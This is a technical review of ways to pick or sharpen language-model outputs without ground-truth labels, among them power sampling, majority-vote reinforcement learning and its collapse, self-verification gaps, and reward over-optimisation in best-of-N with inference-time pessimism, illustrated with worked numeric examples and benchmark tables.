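The weights lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 points. The table shows four of these combinations, along with SoftSat, the fix that Yang and colleagues propose.

| Model and benchmark | One response | Plain vote | Power-weighted vote | SoftSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4B, LiveAoPSBench | 21.5% | 34.1% | 15.7% | 33.1% |
| Nemotron-4B, PHYSICS | 18.9% | 23.9% | 16.9% | 23.6% |
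| Qwen3.5-9B, PHYSICS | 69.4% | 72.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Ministral-8B, BigCodeBench | 29.1% | 33.4% | 34.8% | 34.9% |

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the losses. The first is that sharpening can raise the total probability of correct responses but raise the probability of a wrong answer even more. In one setting, the typical probability of a correct response rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's lead over the most likely wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072, so pass@k would have improved while the vote got worse.

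The second reason is that the same exponent has very different effects on different problems. If two responses differ by 1 nat in log-probability, cubing their probabilities gives the more likely one about 20 times the weight of the other. If they differ by 10 nats, the more likely one gets practically all the weight.

This second effect also limits what the experiment can show about the power distribution. When one response holds nearly all the weight, the vote amounts to best-of-8 by log-probability, with the same preference for short responses. That could explain why Nemotron's weighted vote did worse than a single response on two benchmarks. Yang and colleagues checked their shortcut against repeated runs of Power-SMC, and the final answers agreed on 99.55% of 1,118 questions. But in that check they weighted candidates from one Power-SMC run, which are already closer to the target distribution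 than ordinary responses are.

SoftSat replaces each response's log-probability with its rank among the eight, so the weights no longer depend on how far apart the probabilities are. The weight rises with rank and then levels off, so the top few responses count equally. At the settings used, the highest-ranked response has only about 1.5 times the weight of the lowest, which makes the method close to a plain vote. It beat the plain vote in five of the nine combinations, tied in one and lost in three, with differences between −1.0 and +1.5 points. It removes the large losses, but the evidence that it improves on plain voting is weak.

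Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, sharpen the answers directly. They split a response into its reasoning z and its final answer a, and add up the probability of each answer over all reasoning that leads to it:

m(a|x) = Σ π(z, a|x)

The sum runs over every possible z. They then raise m(a|x), rather than π(y|x), to the power α. As α grows, this distribution concentrates on the answer with the highest total probability, which is the answer that majority voting estimates.

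When α is a whole number K, m(a|x)^K equals the average of a product. The product multiplies together the probabilities of answer a after each of K independently sampled pieces of reasoning. Their method approximates this in three steps:

1. Sample K pieces of reasoning, stopping each before the final answer.
2. For every possible next token of the answer, multiply together the probabilities it has after each piece of reasoning, then rescale the products to sum to one.
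3. Sample a token from the result, add it to the shared answer and repeat.

Suppose K is 2 and the answer is a single digit. After the first piece of reasoning, "7" has probability 0.9 and "8" has 0.1. After the second, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.36 and 0.06, so the method writes "7" with probability 0.86. For longer answers, rescaling at each token is only an approximation, for the same reason that a low temperature differs from the power distribution. Using several groups of reasoning reduces the error, but with the total fixed at 32 pieces, no way of dividing them into groups was consistently better.

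Arzhantsev and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 models. The table compares the method at K = 32 with a majority vote over 32 responses. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with stricter tests, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests.

| Model and task | Ordinary sampling | Majority vote | Answer-level sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 70.9% | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HumanEval+ | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.7% |
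| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 84.5% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 29.6% | 30.9% | 34.3% |

Voting was slightly better than answer-level sharpening for mathematics but worse for code. On MATH500 with Qwen3-4B, response-level power sampling scored below ordinary sampling, at either 64.8% or 69.4%, since the paper gives both figures. It scored 89.0% on HumanEval+, but with responses of up to 8,192 tokens it took 115 minutes per problem, compared with 3 minutes for answer-level sharpening.

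The limit on response length probably exaggerates the gains over ordinary sampling. Under ordinary sampling, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 29.2% to 70.9% as the limit went from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B still did better at the highest limit, with 80.6%. Many of the 4B model's responses must have been cut off before they finished. With 32 attempts, some are likely to finish within the limit even when a single attempt would not. Voting has the same advantage, so the comparison between best-of-N and voting is fairer.

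Answer-level sharpening also solves only part of the problem for code. It adds up the probabilities of different lines of reasoning that lead to the same program text, but it still treats two programs that do the same thing as separate answers if their text differs, so their probabilities are not combined.

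## When the model's confidence and correctness disagree

Sharpening improves accuracy only where a model's probable responses tend to be right. For the power distribution, this condition has an exact form.

### The condition for a gain

Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, so that its average is the model's accuracy. Raising α slightly changes the probability of each response at the rate

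π_α(y|x) × (log π(y|x) − L)

where L is the average log-probability of responses drawn from π_α. Responses with above-average log-probability become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Adding up these changes over the correct responses gives the rate at which accuracy changes:

Cov(true reward, log π(y|x))

This is the covariance between true reward and log-probability under the current power distribution. It is positive when the two tend to rise together. Tomihari and Sato prove that the formula holds for any true reward. When every response is simply right or wrong, the covariance equals

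p(1 − p) × (mean log-probability of right responses − mean log-probability of wrong responses)

where p is the current accuracy. A slightly higher exponent therefore helps on a question exactly when the right responses have the higher average log-probability. It changes nothing if the model is always right or always wrong.

In the two-step example, the average log-probability at α = 1 is −1.63. If the likely B response, with a log-probability of −1.02, is the correct one, the covariance is 0.36 × (−1.02 + 1.63), or about +0.22. If the four A endings are correct instead, each with a log-probability of −1.90, the covariance is 0.6 × (−1.90 + 1.63), or about −0.16. Raising α from 1 to 1.1 would raise accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points in the first case and lower it by about 1.6 in the second.

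The effect of sharpening on accuracy can change sign as α rises. Suppose a model gives one wrong response with probability 0.2, four right responses with probability 0.1 each, and forty other wrong responses with probability 0.01 each. Its accuracy is 40%. Mild sharpening mostly removes the unlikely errors, and accuracy reaches 49% at α = 1.5. With much stronger sharpening, the most probable response, which is wrong, gains most of the probability, and accuracy falls to 20% at α = 4.

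Tomihari and Sato tested the formula on MATH500 with artificial rewards whose correlation with the self-reward ranged from positive to negative. The gain from power sampling grew roughly in line with the covariance. They also applied power sampling to a model with random weights, which raised its average log-probability per token from −13.4 to −12.4 but left its accuracy at zero. This control is an extreme case, because a model with no correct responses has zero covariance whatever probabilities it assigns.

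Computing the covariance requires knowing which responses are correct. Without labels, a user has to rely on evidence from other tasks about how well a model's scores track correctness.

### How well models judge their own answers

The same reasoning applies when the model grades its own responses. Suppose a model is right half the time and accepts 80% of its right responses and 60% of its wrong ones. Among the accepted responses, 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30), or 57%, are right. This gain of 7 percentage points is the generation–verification gap, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use in *Mind the Gap* to measure a model's capacity for self-improvement. Their relative gap divides the gain by the model's original error rate, which here gives 7/50, or 14%. They calculate the relative gap for each question and then average the results.

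Song and colleagues drew 128 responses per question from models without instruction training and had each model check its own responses. In one method, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect". In others, the model reasoned in writing before giving a verdict or a score out of ten, or compared responses in a knockout tournament.

They measured the gap before any further training so that side effects of training would not affect the measurement. When they later trained two of the models on their accepted responses, accuracy rose by more than the gap could explain, because the models had also learned to put answers in the required format.

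The table shows results on GSM8K when Qwen-1.5 models kept only the responses that they scored at least 8 out of 10.

| Model size | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The gap in points hardly changed from 4B upwards, but larger models make fewer errors, so the same gap removes a larger share of them. Song and colleagues report that the relative gap rises steadily with pre-training compute. The results here broadly agree, although the 7B model scored below the 4B one, and instruction-tuned Qwen models did not show this trend.

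They also conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, but their figures are more mixed. For Qwen-2 0.5B, written scores gave a gap of less than one point, while filtering by the probability of "Correct" gave gaps from +4.6 to −6.6 points, depending on the cut-off.

The gap was close to zero on factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of them correctly, and filtering changed that accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model needs the same knowledge to check a fact as to state it. The only check they tried on this task was the probability the model gave to "Correct", so another kind might have done better.

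Completed Sudoku grids are much easier to check in principle, but checking them can still be too hard for a particular model. On 4-by-4 puzzles, Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% and gained nothing from checking its work. Llama 3 70B also gained nothing. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8%, and 25.8% of the solutions it accepted were right.

When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models of four sizes on the models' own accepted GSM8K responses, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size.

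Asking a model to check an answer can be a far better guide to whether the answer is right than its log-probability. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the two on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by measuring the chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one. Random scores would give 50%. Average log-probability reached only about 56% for Qwen models of both 1.5B and 7B parameters, while self-checking reached about 77% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The advantage of self-checking was less consistent on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and it varied between model families.

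Models tend to be worse at catching their own mistakes than those of other models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered medical questions about images, and each then judged all the wrong answers. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the others. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that, across 12 models, verifiers accepted wrong solutions more readily the more closely the solver's solutions resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from a verifier from another model family.

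Models differ in whether they overrate their own responses. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias after controlling for response quality. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses too high, two weaker Claude models did so only slightly, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low.

Repeating the check with the same model may also add little. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), repeat reviews by one model shared 52–62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37–46%.

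A second model can also help by supplying the reward. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to write responses that a verifier model rates as probable. The trained model won 63% of comparisons with the untrained one when Qwen2.5-0.5B itself was the verifier, and 70% when the verifier was a Gemma model. The Gemma model was larger as well as independent, so either difference could explain the better result. Even a verifier with random weights produced a win rate of 55.8%, so some of the gain did not come from the verifier's ability to judge quality.

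### Reinforcement learning from a majority vote

Selection leaves the model unchanged, so an error on one question stays there. Training can reinforce the error and spread it to other questions. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, study reinforcement learning with what they call intrinsic rewards, which come from the model's own confidence or from agreement among its samples. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

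Their main example gives a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority answer among N samples, and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The best solution multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. If the majority answer has a total probability of p, one full step changes this to

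p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

At β = 1, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.64. The formula has no term for correctness, so a wrong majority answer gains as much as a right one.

A full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). If the updated model then becomes the reference for the next step, the odds grow by the same factor again, and the probability goes from 0.64 to 0.83 and then 0.93. He and colleagues prove that this continues until the model always gives the majority answer. They make two assumptions:

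- The majority answer to the question never changes during training.
- Every update raises its probability. The proof uses a stronger version, in which each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the best solution.

The probability of all other answers then shrinks geometrically. Each full step eventually multiplies it by e^(−1/β), and smaller steps slow the decline. Responses that give the majority answer keep their probabilities relative to one another. In a check on four MATH problems, with 1,024 samples per step, the majority answer's share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% within 50 steps.

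The result depends on updating the reference along with the model. If the penalty were always computed against the original model, the probability in the example would stop at 0.64.

The theorem also does not predict a general loss of accuracy. If the model converged to its original majority answer on every question, a single response would be as accurate as a majority vote by the original model, which would improve single-response accuracy on most benchmarks.

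### Rise and fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem, and tested it on the American competitions AIME and AMC. At first, training on the majority vote matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the samples agreed with the vote more and more often while accuracy fell.

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the KL penalty and the number of updates per batch. The model eventually declined under nearly every setting, and combining the most stable choices only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. The model collapsed sooner with larger votes, within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass with eight or fewer. They attribute this to larger votes reinforcing the majority answer more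 strongly.

The symptoms depended on the reward. Accuracy declined slowly when the reward was majority voting or self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers.

Rewards that average over tokens led to repetition instead. Suppose a 100-token response has an average log-probability of −0.30 per token. Adding 200 repetitive tokens, each with probability 0.99, raises the average to −0.11 without adding anything useful. He et al. saw this failure both with average log-probability and with a reward for concentrated next-token predictions. Length normalisation corrects the bias towards short responses when selecting among samples, but it can cause repetition when used in training.

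### Training on single problems

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained the same model separately on each of 25 MATH problems, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the greedy answer stayed right or wrong, and the model only became more confident. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong.

In the two cases that improved, the highest-scoring sample was usually correct even though the greedy answer was wrong. The two-step example has the same structure when the likely B response is correct. In the case that got worse, the highest-scoring sample kept switching between right and wrong.

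Training a model on a wrong answer to one problem can still help it on others. He et al. took six problems for which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong and trained the model on each one separately. The model's greedy answers went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training data. But these same two problems had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were already good candidates for sharpening. The result does not show how often such training would help on an ordinary unseen problem.

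A broader test used 32 training problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on AIME and AMC had risen. The model cannot have learned correct answers from these rewards. It may have learned something more general, such as finishing in the required format. He and colleagues cite this as an earlier explanation for the first gains in this kind of training.

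### Why more problems can make training less stable

He and colleagues found that training on fewer problems made collapse less likely. After 600 steps on each training set, the model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. Training on the 40 problems of one AMC test also avoided collapse and improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME.

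He et al. suggest that a model can adapt to a few problems without changing much of its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

Their theorem cannot explain the effect of set size, because it treats each question separately. It also does not fit the timing of the collapse. Each step used 64 problems, so the runs with 16 and 32 samples collapsed before training repeated any problem. Training on some problems must have damaged the model's answers to others.

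Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism for this. In Ding's mathematical model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and different problems favour different ones. Every problem has a parameter of its own, and one shared parameter shifts all the problems towards the same answer. In a language model, a general preference for a certain number or format could play that role. With a vote over three samples, training pushes a problem towards + with an average strength of

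p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the current probability of +. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.6 and the other half p = 0.4. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel in the shared parameter. If chance shifts every problem five percentage points towards +, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025. They no longer cancel, and the shared parameter moves further towards +.

When the model is confident on both problems, training reverses such a shift. If the probabilities start at 0.9 and 0.1 and both rise by two percentage points, the pushes are +0.062 and −0.080. The negative push is larger, so the shared parameter moves back. This happens when the favoured answer's probability is above about 0.79.

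Training eventually moves each problem past that line, but this takes longer when there are more problems, because each one supplies a smaller share of the training signal. The shared parameter receives the signal from all of them, so a larger training set gives a shared shift more time to grow. Above a critical size, every problem ends up with the same answer.

Ding tested this by having a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, compare sums of digits. When the network's design ruled out a shared shift, no run collapsed. Adding a shared shift back caused collapse again. Rewarding the network for keeping its two answers balanced stopped it from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance.

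The theory was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. One network with a calculated risk of zero collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the mechanism is a plausible but unproven explanation for the results of He and colleagues.

### Whether collapse is inevitable

He and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable once training goes beyond the model's existing knowledge. Their results vary widely between models. When trained on majority votes, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A 1.5B Qwen model that had first been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses remained stable throughout its run. Larger models were not more stable, as Qwen3-1.7B lasted longer than Qwen3-4B.

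These differences may be useful for choosing a model to train. He et al. define the collapse step as the point when reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of samples for which the vote gives the same reward as the answer key would. By then, almost every sample agrees with a wrong majority answer. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers, and finding the collapse step took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training.

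The evidence for this predictor is still limited. Three of the models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. Calculating reward accuracy as He and colleagues define it also requires correct answers, although they say the method needs none.

Their tests don't rule out that a much stronger KL penalty might prevent collapse, though it would also limit how much the model could gain. They used no penalty by default, and adding one with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. But that β is so small that, even if the penalty were always measured against the original model, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^200.

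Self-certainty is a partial exception because it remained stable regardless of the number of samples, although it brought little improvement. The general argument about intrinsic rewards in He et al. does not cover it, because a response can have high self-certainty without being probable. However, the self-certainty runs and the stable Qwen run were short and might have failed had they continued.

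Training can also do better than the theorem allows. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, using majority votes and no correct answers. A single response from the trained model was right 68.1% of the time on those problems, compared with 50.8% for a majority vote over 1,024 responses from the original model. The difference is about five problems. Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right during training, contrary to the first assumption.

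The experiments therefore support the claim that models of up to 8B parameters usually collapse if they train for long enough on many problems with confidence or agreement as the only reward and little or no KL penalty. They do not establish that collapse is inevitable.

Self-checking gave better results on a task where answers are easy to verify. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own expressions against written rules, and its judgment served as the reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit mistakes in its own checking, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of correct solutions kept rising, and both models ultimately performed much better than versions trained with average log-probability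 as the reward.

He and colleagues classify this reward as external because checking arithmetic is much easier than finding a solution. It is still a self-reward in the sense used here, because the model itself produced the verdicts. The method depended on how well the model could follow the checking instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two prompts, while the instruction-tuned version improved with both, from above 60% to above 80%.

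## Why more samples can hurt when the reward model is flawed

A reward model can supply information that the base model lacks, but choosing the highest-scoring response also favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad, but the reward model mistakenly scores it above all others. Best-of-N returns it whenever it is among the candidates, and the chance of that rises from 1% at N = 10 to 63% at N = 1,000.

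More samples also make good responses more likely to appear, so quality can rise before it falls. Suppose the reward model gives the overrated response (0.1% of samples) a score of 1, right responses (10% of samples) 0.8, and all other wrong responses 0. Best-of-N is right when the pool contains a right response but not the overrated one, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.899^N. Accuracy climbs from 10% with one sample to 95% at N = 44, then falls to 37% at N = 1,000, while the average score of the selected response keeps rising. This fall in true reward as the reward model's score rises is called reward over-optimisation.

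### Measurements of the decline

The first systematic measurement came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the true reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. They then selected responses with the small models and graded them with the large one.

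The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, its gain over a single sample closely followed the curve

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, numbers chosen only for illustration, the peak is 1.25 standard deviations at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The gain would not return to zero until about 200 billion samples, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

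Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000, and its predictions held. With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger base model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

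More samples can still help when the scores contain random noise. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, choosing the best of 100 raises the true reward by 1.77 standard deviations instead of 2.51, and further samples raise it more. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favouring length after it has stopped helping. They did not test this explanation directly. Their experiment also could not detect errors that the gold model shares with the smaller reward models, since all of them use the GPT-3 architecture.

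A newer measurement uses answer correctness as the true reward. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected answers with OASST, a small open reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Both results come from that one reward model, so they show how bad the problem can get but are weaker evidence of its usual severity.

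The quality of the training labels matters too. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment with 25% label noise, about the rate at which human raters disagree, in which best-of-N got worse once N exceeded 16.

More training data raises the peak gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and found that the peak gain grew in proportion to √(log M). This fitted far better than M or √M, but for the smallest reward model it was almost indistinguishable from log M.

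They also prove a limit for a simplified setting in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed. With a KL budget of K nats, the gain is at most

√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

standard deviations, where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM). For best-of-N, this means that N can grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Their matching guarantee is weaker, though, and supports growth only in proportion to √M.

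### A bound that falls and then rises

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues analyse the decline without assuming a particular pattern of errors. They measure the reward model's error on a prompt by

ε² = average of (reward model's score − true reward)²

over responses from the base model. In the opening example, the true reward is 1 for right responses and 0 for the rest. The 10% of right responses each have an error of 0.2 and the overrated response has an error of 1, so ε² is 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.005, and ε is about 0.07.

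As before, C is the coverage coefficient relative to a target that the user would like to match, and a high value means poor coverage. The shortfall, or regret, is the target's average true reward minus that of best-of-N. Once N is somewhat larger than C, the shortfall is at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term reflects the risk that the pool contains nothing as good as the target's responses, and it falls as 1/N.

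The second term comes from the reward model's errors. Because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely, it can concentrate on the responses with the largest errors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average size of the error under any new distribution by √(C′ × ε²), where C′ is that distribution's coverage coefficient. For best-of-N, C′ is at most N, so the term grows as √N.

Dropping the constants and logarithms shows the shape of the bound. With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, it becomes 10/N + 0.01 × √N:

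| N | Falling term | Rising term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is lowest near N = 159. It shows how a worst-case bound changes with N, and the actual shortfall can be much smaller. In the opening example, where C is also 10, the same expression never falls below 0.70, but the actual shortfall at N = 44 is only about 0.05.

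### What tuning N can and cannot achieve

Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a true reward and a reward model with error ε for which the shortfall is at least ¼ × √(C × ε²). No amount of sampling can remove this shortfall, because the method has no access to the true reward.

Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. Huang and colleagues construct cases with good coverage in which its shortfall grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that for any N, there are cases with a shortfall on the order of ε^(2/3), while the unavoidable part is proportional to ε. If a better reward model cuts ε tenfold, the unavoidable part also shrinks tenfold, but the worst-case guarantee for best-of-N improves by a factor of only about 4.6.

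N has to be large enough to find good responses but small enough to avoid the reward model's worst errors, and the best value can differ from prompt to prompt.

Best-of-N has a stronger guarantee under uniform coverage, which is the largest ratio between the target's probability for a response and the base model's, rather than the average ratio. If this largest ratio is C∞ and N is at least C∞, the first term of the bound falls exponentially, as R × e^(−N/C∞), so a much smaller N is enough. With C∞ = 10 and ε = 0.01, 46 samples bring the simplified bound down to about 0.08. The shortfall shrinks with ε at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

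The two kinds of coverage can differ greatly. Suppose the target gives one response with probability 0.999, which is twice the base model's probability, and another with probability 0.001, which is 1,000 times the base model's. The ratio of target to base probability averages about 3 over the target's responses, but its maximum is 1,000. When responses are either right or wrong, the natural target is the base model restricted to its right responses. Every right response then has a ratio of 1/p, where p is the base model's accuracy, so the two kinds of coverage are equal.

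### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues propose a method that gives the two jobs to two separate settings. N controls how many samples the method may draw, and a second number, β, controls how far it may move from the base model. They call it inference-time pessimism, after the principle in reinforcement learning of distrusting high estimates that rest on little evidence. It has four steps:

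1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max((score − λ)/β, 0) over these responses is exactly 1.
3. Draw responses one at a time. Reject any that score below λ, and accept the others with probability (score − λ)/(R − λ).
4. Return the first response accepted. If N draws produce none, return one further sample.

In the opening example, setting β to 0.05 gives a cut-off of about 0.31. The method accepts the overrated response every time it appears, accepts a right response 71% of the time, and never accepts the other wrong ones. Right responses are 100 times as common as the overrated one, so 98.6% of the responses it accepts are right. Step 3 takes about 14 draws on average. A budget of a million samples only makes the estimate of λ more precise, whereas best-of-N with a million samples would almost certainly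 return the overrated response.

The acceptance rule samples approximately from the distribution that maximises

average score − β × (C′ − 1)/2

where C′ is again the new distribution's coverage coefficient. The penalty, known as the χ² divergence, therefore limits the same quantity that multiplies the reward model's error in the bound. No response can become more than about R/β times as likely as under the base model, and this cap does not depend on N. With best-of-N, the corresponding cap is N itself, so every extra sample loosens it.

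With enough samples, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

Too much caution increases the second term, and too little increases the third. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √(C × ε²), which matches the unavoidable shortfall up to a constant factor. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, β is about 0.003 and the sum is about 0.09, compared with a minimum of 0.19 for best-of-N. Reaching 0.09 takes at least a few hundred samples.

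The guarantee sets a floor on performance, but if the method starts above that floor, more samples can still lower its performance towards it. The choice of β also matters. In the opening example, β = 0.0001 raises the cut-off to 0.9, so only the overrated response can pass. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which users rarely know, so in practice they have to tune it on questions with known answers.

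### How well pessimism worked

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and repeatedly drew subsamples from them. The table shows some results for Phi-3-Mini with 8,192 samples, as the percentage change in accuracy from a single response. The reward models range in size from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to Armo-RM, with 7 billion.

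| Task and reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GSM8K, Armo-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MMLU, Gemma-RM | +7.6% | +14.3% |
| MATH, Llama-RM | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| MATH, Armo-RM | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Pessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report its results for the best β but fix N at 8,192 for best-of-N, even though a user who could tune β could also tune N. Over-optimisation is likely to be severe at that N.

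They suggest that the differences are small because answers to these tasks are only right or wrong, and the theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal in that case. Tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, would be a better test. Pessimism helped most clearly with OASST on GSM8K, where it prevented a loss. Even there it gained less than 1% over a single response, because a cautious selector cannot add information that the reward model lacks.

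### Penalising individual responses

Yu, Wu and Block argue that inference-time pessimism is too conservative because it limits how far the whole distribution can move, regardless of which unusual responses the reward model is likely to misjudge. They instead subtract a separate penalty from each response's score.

The penalty is estimated using a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses from the base model. The network tends to be less accurate on responses unlike those it was trained on, so its squared error indicates how unusual a response is. In this experiment, the network was trained only on responses to GSM8K training questions. The table shows accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

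| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Lowest penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. But on two of the three tasks, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most ordinary response worked best. Adding this reward model's scores to the penalty therefore made results worse on those tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the penalty would work with a good reward model. The MATH-500 scores are surprisingly low for a model that solves most of GSM8K, so problems with the answer format may have affected them.

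### Soft and regularised best-of-N

Soft best-of-N picks one of the N samples at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/β). A very small β gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large β gives a single random sample. As N grows, the output approaches a fixed distribution, the base model's probabilities multiplied by e^(score/β) and rescaled. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, when scores are bounded, the relative difference in average score between soft best-of-N and this distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

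Soft best-of-N also separates the sample budget from the regularisation. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that its KL divergence from the base model is at most R/β for every N. But its exponential weighting favours high scores much more strongly than the rule in inference-time pessimism does. In the opening example with unlimited samples, soft best-of-N is right 93% of the time at β = 0.1 but only 65% at β = 0.05, with the overrated response accounting for nearly all the errors. Huang and colleagues note that distributions of this kind can fall short of the optimal guarantee for every choice of β.

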